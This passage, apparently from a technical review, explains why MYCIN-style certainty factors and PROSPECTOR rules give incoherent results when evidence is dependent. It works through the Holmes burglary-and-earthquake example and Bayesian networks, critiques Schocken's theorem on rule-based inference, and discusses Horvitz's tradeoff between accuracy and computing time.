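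The additional numbers were often inconsistent. Experts stated the prior probability of the complication separately, although it follows from the probability of the disease and the probabilities of the complication in the sick and in the well. Suppose an expert says that the complication occurs in 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the well, that 30 percent of patients have the disease, and that 50 percent have the complication. The first three figures imply that 34 percent have the complication. If a weak symptom now raises the probability of disease from 30 to 40 percent, the weighted average gives 42 percent for the complication. Evidence for the disease would then lower the probability of its complication from the expert's 50 percent to 42 percent.

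Correcting the prior was impractical because the same proposition might appear in many other rules. Duda, Hart and Nilsson instead replaced the line with two straight segments, one below the condition's prior probability and one above it, which meet at the expert's prior for the conclusion. In the example, this raises the probability of the complication from 0.5 to about 0.56. The probability now moves in a sensible direction, but no joint distribution is consistent with all four of the expert's figures, so PROSPECTOR was incoherent here too, despite using real likelihood ratios.

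Van der Gaag warned that builders could not convert a rule base between MYCIN and PROSPECTOR just by exchanging certainty factors for conditional probabilities. In PROSPECTOR, the rule "if e, then h" also meant that evidence against e was evidence against h, but the rule had no such implication in MYCIN. Given the same rules, the two systems could therefore rank the conclusions differently or reach different ones.

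## What goes wrong when pieces of evidence depend on each other, and how does a Bayesian network avoid it?

MYCIN and PROSPECTOR apply each rule without regard to the others, which works well only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is known. Some kinds of dependence cause large errors and can even make a rule move a belief in the wrong direction.

### Detachment and locality

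A rule in logic can be applied on its own. Anyone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they never meet, no matter how the person learned that the lines are parallel (detachment) or what else the person knows (locality). Judea Pearl separated these two properties in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). A year earlier, Heckerman and Horvitz had made the underlying argument in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, which was that the modularity of rules that prove their conclusions usually doesn't extend to rules that only make their conclusions more likely.

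A proven hypothesis stays proven whatever else is learned, but when a hypothesis is only likely, the effect of new evidence may depend on earlier evidence. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1988), Heckerman and Horvitz imagine someone holding one of three urns, chosen at random. The first contains one white ball and one black, the second two white, and the third two black. The person draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If the first ball is black, the probability of the first urn stays at one third, so the rule "if black, then first urn" needs a certainty factor of 0. If the first ball is white, the third urn is ruled out and drawing a black ball next proves that the urn is the first, so the same rule needs a certainty factor of 1.

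A builder can still add or delete such a rule and the program will run, which Heckerman and Horvitz call syntactic modularity. Semantic modularity means that the numbers on the remaining rules are still right after the change. Heckerman and Horvitz thought people had assumed that syntactic modularity implied semantic modularity. MYCIN's builders conceded that many of their rules were not semantically modular.

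Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), found the same assumption as MYCIN's in INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. Experts rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a finding should suggest a disease, and the program added up the ratings as part of each disease's score. The experts were asked for something close to the probability of the disease given the finding, but adding these ratings treats them as separate changes in belief that stay the same whatever other findings the patient has.

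### Two phone calls and an earthquake

The standard example of the problem is a story in Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983). Heckerman later worked through a numerical version using both certainty factors and probabilities.

Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Dr. Watson, who says that the burglar alarm is sounding at Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker. A second neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, who drinks but is much more reliable, reports the same thing. Three rules cover the situation:

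- if Watson calls, then alarm (0.5)
- if Gibbons calls, then alarm (0.9)
- if alarm, then burglary (0.99)

The parallel rule combines the two calls into a certainty factor for the alarm of 0.5 + 0.9 - 0.45 = 0.95. The serial rule then gives burglary a certainty factor of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 - 0.94), or about 17. Heckerman puts the prior probability of a burglary at 1 in 10,000, so the calls raise it only to about 17 in 10,000, or 1 in 600.

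The probabilities give nearly the same answer. In Heckerman's figures, the alarm sounds in 95 percent of burglaries and about 1 percent of the time otherwise. If it is sounding, Watson calls with probability 0.8 and Gibbons with probability 0.4. If it is silent, they call with probabilities 0.4 and 0.04. The chance of both calls is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 with the alarm and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 without it. This gives

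P(both calls | burglary) = 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.305

P(both calls | no burglary) = 0.0101 × 0.32 + 0.9899 × 0.016 = 0.0191

The likelihood ratio is 16, compared with 17 from the rules. The rules come close because they correctly link the calls to burglary only through the alarm. Heckerman considers this an improvement over simple Bayes, which would treat the calls as independent given the burglary. But with his numbers, simple Bayes also gives about 17, so the gain is negligible.

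Holmes now remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm. He turns on the radio and hears a report of one. The rule base needs two more rules, "if newscast, then earthquake" (0.9998) and "if earthquake, then alarm" (0.96). The calculation becomes:

1. From the newscast to the alarm: 0.9998 × 0.96 = 0.96.
2. The alarm, with the two calls added: 0.95 + 0.96 - 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.998.
3. From the alarm to burglary: 0.99 × 0.998 = 0.988.

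The certainty factor has risen to about 0.99, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 83, so the news of an earthquake has made a burglary five times as likely as it was after the calls. Holmes would conclude the opposite. An earthquake is a plausible cause of the alarm, so he has less reason to suspect a burglar. In Kim and Pearl's phrase, the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

Probability theory agrees with Holmes. Heckerman gives an earthquake a prior probability of 3 in 10,000, and a newscast about one a probability of 0.9 if it happened and 0.0002 if it didn't. The report therefore makes an earthquake 57 percent likely. An earthquake sets off the alarm one time in five, so if there was an earthquake and no burglary, the chance of both calls is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.016 = 0.077. Without either it is 0.019. Averaging these over the 57 and 43 percent gives

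P(both calls | no burglary, newscast) = 0.57 × 0.077 + 0.43 × 0.019 = 0.052

If there was a burglary, the chance of both calls hardly changes, at 0.31. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 5.9, and the probability of a burglary falls from 16 to 6 in 10,000.

Meanwhile the probability that the alarm is sounding has risen from 17 to 73 percent. A rule from alarm to burglary with one positive number can't lower belief in a burglary when belief in the alarm rises. Detachment fails here because the source of the increase matters. The increase should carry over to burglary if it comes from the phone calls, but not if it comes from the earthquake. In general, as Heckerman explains following Pearl, a diagnostic inference (from effect to cause) can feed another diagnostic inference, but a predictive one (from cause to effect) should not.

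The input certainty factors do not cause the error. Watson is twice as likely to call when the alarm is sounding as when it is not, which gives a certainty factor of 0.5 under the likelihood-ratio definition. The other four certainty factors follow from the probabilities in the same way.

### Adding a rule to correct the others

A builder who noticed the mistake might add the rule "if earthquake, then burglary" with a certainty factor of -0.7. With the calls and the newscast, van Melle's formula for opposite signs then gives (0.988 - 0.7)/(1 - 0.7) = 0.96, which is still higher than the 0.94 before the newscast.

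Heckerman objects that the new rule, whatever number it carries, applies even when nobody has telephoned, which is a failure of locality. Earthquakes and burglaries are independent, so without a call the newscast should leave the probability of a burglary at 1 in 10,000. In his rule base, the newscast alone raises the certainty factor for burglary to 0.95 by way of the alarm, and the corrective rule lowers it only to 0.83, when it should be 0.

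| What Holmes knows | CF of burglary | Probability implied by the CF | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls | 0.94 | 17 in 10,000 | 16 in 10,000 |
| Two calls and newscast | 0.99 | 83 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| The same, with corrective rule | 0.96 | 25 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Newscast only | 0.95 | 20 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, with corrective rule | 0.83 | 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

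A certainty factor of -0.95 for the corrective rule works better. The newscast alone then has almost no effect, and the calls and newscast together put the probability of a burglary at about 4 in 10,000, close to the correct 6. But this works only for strong evidence of an earthquake. Suppose that instead of hearing the newscast, Holmes notices a rattling window, which is 100 times as likely in an earthquake as otherwise. Earthquakes are so rare that one is still only 3 percent likely, so the probability of a burglary should fall only from 16 to 15 in 10,000. The rules cut it to 5 in 10,000 because the rattle has a certainty factor of 0.99 for an earthquake, almost as high as the newscast's. The value of -0.95 also works only because it cancels the 0.99 × 0.96 on the route through the alarm. Changing either of those rules requires changing the corrective rule too, so the rules are no longer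 separate.

The builder could instead write one rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz did this for the version with one phone call. They gave burglary a certainty factor of 0.8 after a call without a newscast, 0.1 after a call with a newscast, and slightly negative values in the two cases where nobody calls. These rules can be accurate, but each additional yes/no observation doubles their number, and none of them contains the fact that burglaries and earthquakes both set off the alarm.

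Medical rule-writers had met the same difficulty. *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986) discusses a rule from Clancey's critique of MYCIN: if the patient has a petechial rash (small spots of bleeding under the skin) and does not have leukemia, then *Neisseria*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, may be present. The leukemia condition is a handwritten form of explaining away, needed because leukemia can also cause the rash. A program that also had to diagnose leukemia would need a second rule, inferring leukemia from the rash when *Neisseria* is absent. The two rules then form a loop, and the result may depend on which finding the program considers first. Henrion wanted the program to store only the medical fact that either disease can cause the rash, and to work out both inferences from it.

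Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, considered a simpler fix. The program would label each belief as coming from a cause or from an effect, and would not let a belief that rests only on a predicted effect trigger a diagnostic rule. MYCIN avoided some of the trouble, he noted, because its rules always led from evidence to hypotheses. Without a rule from earthquake to alarm, Holmes's certainty factor for burglary would stay at 0.94 after the newscast instead of rising absurdly, but it should fall. Letting any known cause rule out all the others would go too far, since many causes are weak. Pearl concluded that a program also needs some measure of each cause's strength, though he thought a rough one might capture most of the benefit.

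### Three reports from one source

Dependence also causes problems when several findings repeat the same information. In Henrion's example, someone hears on the radio that thousands of people may have died in the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. They doubt it at first, but grow more confident as television and newspapers report the same thing. A few days later, they learn that every report came from a single unconfirmed telephone interview. Their confidence should fall back, but the parallel rule gives the same result whether the reports are independent or copied.

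Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose the person being interviewed claims thousands of deaths with probability 0.8 if they occurred and 0.2 if they didn't. Each news organisation then runs the story with probability 0.9 if the interview contained the claim and 0.1 if it didn't. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or 2.8. Two reports have a ratio of 3.8 and three have 4.0, because more reports only make it more certain that the interview contained the claim. The ratio for any number of reports never exceeds 4, the likelihood ratio of the claim itself (0.8/0.2).

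Each report has a certainty factor of 0.65, and the parallel rule combines three of them into 0.96, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 23. If the deaths had a prior probability of 10 percent, three reports should raise it to 31 percent, but the parallel rule raises it to 72 percent. Heckerman adds that the rule gives the evidence too little weight when the sources are negatively correlated.

Certainty factors can handle this case if the builder knows about the interview in advance. With rules from each report to the interview and one from the interview to the deaths, the calculation gives the correct certainty factor of 0.75 and likelihood ratio of 4. Holmes's two calls have the same layout. The rules give the wrong answer when the shared source is missing, and the builder couldn't find the error by checking each rule separately, because each is accurate for a single report.

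### The same story as a Bayesian network

The probabilities used to check Holmes's rules come from a Bayesian network, which Heckerman and others at the time called a belief network. The network's first part is a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The arrows never form a cycle. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to the alarm, earthquake also has one to the newscast, and the alarm has one to each neighbour's call. The second part is a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it.

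| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | none | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 0.96 with both, 0.95 with burglary only, 0.2 with earthquake only, 0.01 with neither |
| Newscast | earthquake | 0.9 with earthquake, 0.0002 without |
| Watson's call | alarm | 0.8 with alarm, 0.4 without |
| Gibbons's call | alarm | 0.4 with alarm, 0.04 without |

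Missing arrows are informative too. The network has no arrow from burglary to Watson's call because Holmes believes that a burglary affects Watson only through the alarm. In general, once we know the values of a variable's parents, the variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects.

These independence claims allow the small tables to define the whole joint distribution. With the first letter of each variable as its symbol,

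P(b, e, a, n, w, g) = P(b) × P(e) × P(a | b, e) × P(n | e) × P(w | a) × P(g | a)

For example, the probability of a burglary, no earthquake, an alarm, no newscast and both calls is 0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.95 × 0.9998 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 3 in 100,000. The network requires 12 numbers instead of the 63 needed to specify the full joint distribution for six yes/no variables. We can answer any question about the variables by adding up the entries in that distribution that match the observations. Dividing the total for "burglary, newscast and both calls" by the total for "newscast and both calls" gives the 6 in 10,000. Faster methods use the missing arrows to avoid adding up every entry.

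*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) gave a recipe for building such a graph. The builder puts the variables in some order and asks the expert which earlier variables directly influence each one. The builder then fills in each variable's table, checking only that each row of probabilities adds up to 1. The product of the tables is always a proper joint distribution, and it reproduces every number the expert gave. PROSPECTOR's experts could contradict themselves by stating a prior for a conclusion when their other figures already determined it. Holmes doesn't have to state a prior for the alarm, because the network calculates it from the tables as about 1 percent.

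The pattern of arrows also shows when one variable bears on another. In the chain from earthquake to alarm to Watson's call, the earthquake bears on the call only until the alarm's state is known. Two effects of one cause follow the same pattern. Watson's call makes Gibbons's more likely, unless Holmes already knows whether the alarm is sounding. By contrast, burglary and earthquake, which are two causes of one effect, are independent until Holmes learns something about the alarm or anything that results from it, such as a phone call. As Pearl put it, causes of the same effect compete with each other and effects of the same cause support each other. Explaining away therefore needs no rule of its own, because it follows from the two arrows into the alarm and correctly disappears when nobody has telephoned.

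Networks are modular in a weaker sense than logical rules. In Heckerman and Horvitz's extension of the story, Holmes realises that it is the first of April and remembers playing a trick on his neighbour a year before. The network needs a new node for April Fools' Day with an arrow to the neighbour's call. Of the existing tables, the builder has to revise only the one for that call. In the rule base with one rule per combination, the number of rules doubles. Shortliffe, who had helped to create the certainty-factor model, came to favour networks. He and Heckerman reviewed the model's limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and judged that networks overcome many of them.

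### Judging symptoms from diseases

Holmes's rules run from the phone calls to the alarm and from the alarm to the burglary, because a rule-based program has to reason from what is observed to what has to be inferred. The tables in his network run from causes to effects. Heckerman considers this a serious practical advantage, citing work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Physicians prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom, and an "if symptom, then disease" rule requires them to estimate the reverse.

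Henrion explained the preference by noting that how often a disease produces a symptom is fairly stable, whereas the probability of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common the disease is, and on how common every other disease with that symptom is. His 1986 paper gives the example of a man whose premarital blood test is positive for syphilis. The test has a false positive rate of 1 percent, and his doctor tells him that he is 99 percent likely to have the disease. But only 1 in 10,000 men of his background has it, so about 100 healthy men test positive for each infected one, and his real chance is about 1 percent. In a clinic where 1 patient in 10 has syphilis, the same result would mean a chance of about 92 percent, if the test misses nobody. The probability attached to a rule "if positive test, then syphilis" would therefore have to change between the two settings, whereas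 in a network only the prior changes. A certainty factor defined by the likelihood ratio would also stay the same, unlike the estimates that MYCIN's experts actually gave.

The order of the variables also affects the size of the network. In Pearl's example, a detector goes off if any of several coins lands heads. If the coins come first, each needs one arrow to the detector, so ten coins need ten arrows. If the detector comes first, each coin depends on the detector and all the coins before it, so ten coins need 55 arrows. Pearl thought people who draw such graphs tend to agree because they all put causes before effects.

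A network doesn't require this order. If Holmes would rather estimate the probability of an earthquake given the newscast, he can reverse that arrow. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Thinking Backward for Knowledge Acquisition* (1987), recommended building the model in whichever direction the expert finds natural, usually from hypothesis to evidence, and letting the computer reverse it for diagnosis. They argued that this is easier for the expert and gives more stable numbers, but experts don't necessarily answer easier questions more accurately.

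### What the builder can still get wrong

A Bayesian network is coherent even if its input probabilities are wrong. Suppose Holmes overestimates Mrs. Gibbons's reliability and puts her chance of calling when the alarm is silent at 0.004 instead of 0.04. After the two calls, the network gives a burglary a probability of 63 in 10,000 instead of 16. If he puts the prior probability of a burglary ten times too high, the answer is also about ten times too high.

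The graph can be wrong too. The network assumes that a burglary affects the calls only through the alarm, which would be false if Holmes suspected that his neighbour was the burglar. Henrion acknowledged that a network makes the same mistake as certainty factors about the Chernobyl reports if the builder draws three separate arrows from the deaths to the reports and leaves out the interview. Pearl pointed out that the independence relations in a graph hold however carelessly someone fills in the tables. Poor numbers therefore can't undo the independence relations in a sound graph, but no choice of numbers can make up for a missing arrow. With a network, the expert chooses the independence assumptions for each problem and can see them in the graph, whereas the certainty-factor formulas build in the same ones every time.

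Stating these dependencies takes extra work. The alarm alone needs four probabilities, one for each combination of its two causes, and a variable with ten yes/no causes could need 1,024. Heckerman and Horvitz accepted that networks require more estimates and more computation than simple rules, but they argued that a rule base representing the same dependencies would take at least as much work, and usually more.

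## Can a rule-based system gain speed by giving up coherence?

A builder might accept some incoherence in return for a system that is quicker to build or run than a Bayesian network. Schocken (1987) argued in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems* that this trade is impossible. His argument relies on a theorem about which problems certainty factors solve correctly. The theorem is wrong as printed, but a corrected version supports part of his conclusion.

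### Decomposable and holistic problems

Schocken considers a hypothesis h and several findings. He assumes that they have a joint distribution, even if nobody could write it down, and that an expert's judgments approximate it. He then defines three kinds of problem:

- A problem is *weakly decomposable* if the findings are independent given the hypothesis, so that P(a and b | h) = P(a | h) × P(b | h).
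- It is *decomposable* if the findings are also independent in the whole population.
- It is *holistic* if it is not even weakly decomposable.

In the earlier example, half of all patients have a disease, and each of two symptoms occurs in 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the well. If the symptoms are independent within each group, 64 percent of the sick have both, and the problem is weakly decomposable. It is not decomposable, because in the whole population the symptoms occur together more often than they would by chance. If instead one symptom causes the other, so that every patient has both or neither, 80 percent of the sick have both and the problem is holistic. Schocken thought that nearly all problems that call for an expert are holistic.

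Schocken judged certainty factors by what he called their rational interpretation, Shortliffe and Buchanan's 1975 definition of a certainty factor as the share of doubt (or of belief) that the evidence removes. According to his theorem, MYCIN's rules for combining evidence agree with this definition if and only if the problem is weakly decomposable. A holistic problem also has a correct answer in probability theory, though a complicated one. He concluded that "one cannot trade rationality for efficiency".

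Schocken was responding to a common defence of certainty factors. Its proponents said that Bayesian methods are practical only when findings are independent, which real findings seldom are, and that certainty factors can handle realistic problems because independence does not appear in their formulas. Schocken replied that independence is a fact about the patients, just as mass is a fact about a brick. The brick's mass stays the same on every planet, even though its weight changes. In the same way, two symptoms can depend on each other even if the calculus cannot express this.

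Schocken's argument poses a dilemma for anyone who chose certainty factors to save effort. If the problem is weakly decomposable, the formulas are coherent, but simple Bayes takes just as little effort. If the problem is holistic, the formulas still produce a number just as quickly, but probability theory gives no reason to believe it. He wrote that such results are not "accountable or testable on rational grounds".

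### When the parallel rule is exact

The theorem can be tested by working out when the parallel rule agrees with the 1975 definition. After a finding a that favours h, the share of doubt that remains is

1 - CF(a) = P(a | not h) / P(a)

The parallel rule multiplies these quantities for two findings. It is therefore exact when

P(a and b | not h) / P(a and b) = [P(a | not h) / P(a)] × [P(b | not h) / P(b)]

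For unfavourable findings, h replaces "not h". The condition is easier to understand when rearranged:

P(a and b | not h) / [P(a | not h) P(b | not h)] = P(a and b) / [P(a) P(b)]

Each side compares how often the findings occur together with how often they would by chance, on the left for patients without the disease and on the right for all patients. The parallel rule is exact when the two sides are equal. Adams and van der Gaag had identified the case where the findings are independent in both groups, which makes each side 1, but the rule is also exact when the sides share any other value.

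In the two-symptom example, the left side of the condition is 0.04/0.04 = 1 and the right side is 0.34/0.25 = 1.36. The problem is weakly decomposable, yet the parallel rule gives a certainty factor of 0.84 where the definition gives 0.882. The rule implies that 8 percent of patients with both symptoms don't have the disease, which is 1.36 times the correct 5.9 percent, the same ratio as between the two sides of the condition.

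The theorem fails in the other direction too. Suppose that the two symptoms overlap slightly more than chance within each group, as in these 70 invented patients:

| | Both symptoms | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 23 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Well | 2 | 5 | 5 | 23 |

Each symptom still occurs in 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the well, so each still has a certainty factor of 0.6. Of the 25 patients with both symptoms, 23 are sick, which gives the probability of 0.92 that the parallel rule implies. The formulas are also right for patients with neither symptom (0.08) and for those with only one, whose two certainty factors cancel and leave the probability at 0.5. But 23 of the 35 sick patients have both symptoms, which is 66 percent rather than the 64 percent expected if the symptoms were independent among the sick, so the problem is holistic. MYCIN's formulas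 are therefore exact on this problem, although the theorem rules that out, and wrong on another where the theorem guarantees that they are exact.

Horvitz and Heckerman had noticed the reason in 1986. Under the 1975 definition, a finding's certainty factor changes once other evidence is known, even if the findings are conditionally independent. When the symptoms are independent within each group, the second one raises the probability of disease from 0.8 to 0.941, which removes 71 percent of the remaining doubt rather than 60 percent. In the table, the symptoms' overlap weakens the second one as evidence just enough to bring that share back to 60 percent.

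### What the theorem can mean

Schocken published his proofs in a revised version, *On the Rational Scope of Probabilistic Rulebased Inference Systems* (June 1987), which also corrected some of the claims. The rule for favourable findings now required independence among patients without the disease, instead of those with it. Schocken also restated his result for the formulas as a whole, saying that if they agree with the definition, the findings must be independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it. He dropped the converse from that result, though his discussion still said "if and only if".

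One step in the proofs is invalid. For unfavourable findings, Schocken sets the parallel rule equal to Bayes' theorem, which shows that two fractions are equal:

P(a and b | h) / P(a and b) = [P(a | h) P(b | h)] / [P(a) P(b)]

He then concludes that the numerators are equal and the denominators are equal. This doesn't follow, because equal fractions can have different numerators and denominators, as 6/3 and 4/2 do. The 70 patients are a counterexample of this kind.

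Even without that mistake, the individual results do not fit together. Schocken requires independence among the well and in the whole population for favourable findings, and independence among the sick and in the whole population for unfavourable ones. A calculus that meets both requirements needs all three kinds of independence. As van der Gaag found, these hold together only if the hypothesis is already settled or one finding is irrelevant. The reason is that if a and b are independent within each group, then

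P(a and b) - P(a) P(b) = P(h) P(not h) × [P(a | h) - P(a | not h)] × [P(b | h) - P(b | not h)]

In the two-symptom example, both sides equal 0.09. If the symptoms are independent in the whole population, the left side is zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. Read literally, Schocken's requirements mean that certainty factors cannot be used for any problem with two useful findings, let alone for all weakly decomposable problems.

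He arrived at the larger class by dividing one formula by the other. *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language* (Schocken and Kleindorfer, 1989) uses the same step. In the two-symptom example, the rule for favourable findings multiplies the probability of being well, 0.5, by 0.4 twice, which gives 0.08. The formula for being sick multiplies 0.5 by 1.6 twice, which gives 1.28, too large to be a probability. But 1.28 divided by 0.08 is 16, the correct odds. Both numbers contain the same error, from assuming that the symptoms are independent in the whole population, and the division cancels it.

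MYCIN never did this division. It calculated the 0.08 and in effect treated the remaining 0.92 as the probability of disease. To get the correct 0.941, it would have had to calculate both numbers and rescale them to add up to 1, as simple Bayes does.

Schocken and Kleindorfer also replaced weak decomposability with a condition they called ratio-form conditional independence and credited to Grosof's *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (1986). It requires only that the likelihood ratio of the findings together equal the product of their separate likelihood ratios. Independence of the findings among the sick and among the well is sufficient for this but not necessary.

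This is exactly the right condition under Heckerman's redefinition, in which 1 - CF is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of a favourable finding. Multiplying these quantities for two findings is correct if and only if their likelihood ratios multiply. So a theorem much like Schocken's is true, but for a different definition of the certainty factor. Changing the definition changes which problems qualify:

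| Patients with both symptoms | 1975 definition: parallel rule | 1975 definition: correct CF | Likelihood-ratio definition: parallel rule | Likelihood-ratio definition: correct CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms independent within each group | 0.84 | 0.882 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| Symptoms overlap slightly (the 70 patients) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.9375 | 0.913 |

The definition also affects how reasonable MYCIN's other formulas look. Schocken and Kleindorfer left out van Melle's formula for combining evidence of opposite signs because they thought it gave absurd results. In their example, one murder suspect has a certainty factor of 0.9 from incriminating evidence and -0.5 from evidence of innocence, and the formula makes this suspect as likely to be guilty as another with a certainty factor of 0.8. Under Heckerman's definition, the evidence incriminates the two suspects equally. Certainty factors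 of 0.9 and -0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 10 and 0.5, and the product of these ratios is 5, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.8. The suspects' probabilities of guilt can still differ, because they also depend on the prior probabilities.

Schocken and Kleindorfer acknowledged that their own analysis also depends on priors, because translating a certainty factor, in its 1975 sense, into a likelihood ratio requires the prior probability of the hypothesis. They therefore rejected the common view that certainty factors make priors unnecessary. Their result covers only combining findings that bear directly on one hypothesis, so it does not justify MYCIN's rules for chains, "and" or "or".

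### Does the conclusion follow?

Redefining certainty factors cannot remove the restriction on which problems they solve correctly, although Schocken conceded in his revised paper that a different definition, or different formulas, might widen the range. Heckerman had shown that if conditionally independent findings are to have separate, fixed effects, the measure of change in belief must depend only on the likelihood ratio. Any formula that combines such measures one at a time is therefore correct only when the likelihood ratios multiply. This supports Schocken's view that the independence assumption comes from the rule-based design itself, whatever numbers are attached to the rules.

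The theorem separates problems where the formulas are exact from those where they are not, but it doesn't measure the errors, which can be small or large. For the two symptoms, the parallel rule gives a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.941, and a surgeon who would operate at anything above 0.5 makes the same decision either way. For the three news reports copied from one interview, it gives 0.72 instead of 0.31. Experiments are needed to find out how often errors of each size occur.

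A lack of probabilistic justification also doesn't rule out trading coherence for speed. Someone who accepts an unreliable number because it comes quickly has made a trade, though perhaps a bad one. Schocken's argument shows that the formulas offer no guarantee about how unreliable that number will be.

A better objection to certainty factors is that simple Bayes is about as fast and is also coherent. On a holistic problem simple Bayes is usually wrong too. For the 70 patients it gives 0.941 instead of 0.92, so the certainty factors are more accurate here. But the simple Bayes probabilities are still coherent, because they come from a possible joint distribution, even though it isn't the true one. Schocken used "rationality" for both coherence and agreement with the true distribution, but a method can have the first without the second. Ignoring dependence saves work and reduces accuracy,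 but a method can do this and remain coherent.

Giving up coherence saves almost no further computing time. When several diseases compete, simple Bayes has to rescale its results to add up to 1, which takes one addition and one division per disease. Certainty factors might still require fewer expert judgments or less work to build the system, but Schocken compares the formulas only on problems whose probabilities are given, which provides little evidence about those savings.

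### Three ways to handle a holistic problem

Schocken saw three options for a builder whose findings are dependent.

The builder can ignore the dependence and apply the rules anyway. Schocken called this "fudging" and believed that most users of commercial rule-based tools did it, though he admitted he had no firm data. He thought the rules would fail on a holistic problem whether they contained certainty factors or probabilities that assumed independence.

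The builder can instead look for a fast, exact method for holistic problems. Schocken considered this "too good to be true" because he suspected that such problems are NP-complete. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem stays fast as the problem grows, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of them.

Schocken offered an analogy with the travelling salesman problem rather than a proof. He imagined writing the calculation of a belief as an optimisation problem with a yes/no variable for each possible interaction among the findings. Just as the salesman's route may not break up into separate loops, the calculation would not be allowed to overlook any dependence. Schocken did not give this formulation, though he said his argument depended on one existing. Another important weakness is that the salesman chooses his route, whereas the joint distribution, not the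 diagnostic program, determines which symptoms interact.

The claim is also too broad, since some holistic problems are easy. Suppose a disease has ten yes/no findings, and only two of them depend on each other given the disease. The problem is holistic by Schocken's definition, but describing the findings among the sick takes only 11 numbers, three for the dependent pair and one for each of the other eight. It would take 10 if all the findings were independent, and 1,023 if they could depend on each other in any way. The calculation is nearly as quick as simple Bayes. Difficulty depends on how many findings interact and in what pattern, which the division into holistic and weakly decomposable problems ignores. Gregory Cooper, a researcher at Stanford, proved a hardness result for general Bayesian networks in the same year, with a different proof.

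Schocken preferred to restructure the problem. The builder adds intermediate hypotheses, such as the interview behind the three news reports, until the findings are roughly independent given the hypotheses they bear on directly, and then applies the rules to the restructured problem. The techniques he recommended included Pearl's method of arranging variables into causal trees. Restructuring cannot repair every rule base. Holmes's rules gave the wrong result about the earthquake even though they already included the alarm as an intermediate hypothesis.

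The restructured problem will usually only approximate the original. Schocken defined the error as the difference between the beliefs the two problems produce, but calculating it requires the answer to the original problem. In the revised paper he suggested that the builder might estimate how close the two structures are. He also hoped for guarantees like those for the travelling salesman problem, where a fast algorithm can find a route at most twice as long as the shortest, provided a direct trip is never longer than a detour. He gave no reason to expect a similar guarantee for beliefs, and a factor of two would be of little use to a doctor, since it allows a probability of 0.4 where the correct one is 0.8.

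### Approximating on purpose

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, started from the opposite assumption, that a reasoner with limited time often *should* settle for less than a full probabilistic analysis. He accepted probability theory as the ideal, but the theory specifies which beliefs are consistent without accounting for the effort of working them out. A delayed answer can be less useful than a worse answer now. He thought that under enough pressure even "devout Bayesians" should prefer a method that breaks the rules of probability.

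Suppose a full analysis takes ten minutes and would be worth 100 points to the patient if it were available immediately, while a crude rule gives an answer worth 70 points at once. If the patient's condition reduces the value of any answer by 2 percent a minute, the full analysis is worth about 82 points when it arrives, so waiting is better. If the loss is 5 percent a minute, the full analysis is worth only about 60 points, so the crude rule is better.

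Horvitz gives the example of a program in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether to give an expensive treatment to a patient whose breathing is getting worse. The program can estimate the probability of a condition by running a simulation, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer the simulation runs. The value of the answer rises with precision and falls with delay, so there is a best moment to stop and act. If the patient's oxygen level drops, the program does better to switch to a method that leaves out less important dependencies, because that method's estimate improves faster at first. If blood pressure collapses, a stored default treatment may be best. Comparing the methods also takes time, so Horvitz accepted that the program must limit how long it spends choosing.

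This answers the claim that nobody can trade rationality for efficiency, but it doesn't justify every shortcut. Horvitz distinguished an approximation, whose result has a well-defined margin of error, from a heuristic, whose performance is uncertain. He also wanted methods whose results improve steadily, without large jumps, as computing time increases, and reach the exact answer given enough time.

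Simulation becomes more accurate as the program draws more samples. The program draws imaginary patients from the joint distribution and counts how many of those with the observed symptoms are sick. In the two-symptom example with independence, about 100 of 300 simulated patients will have both symptoms, and the share of those 100 who are sick will typically be within about 2 percentage points of the correct 94.1 percent. With 30,000 patients, the typical error falls to about 0.2 points. If the observed symptoms rarely occur together, the program may have to draw a huge number of patients to find enough matches. Horvitz reported that the simulation methods of the time were intolerably slow in many realistic cases.

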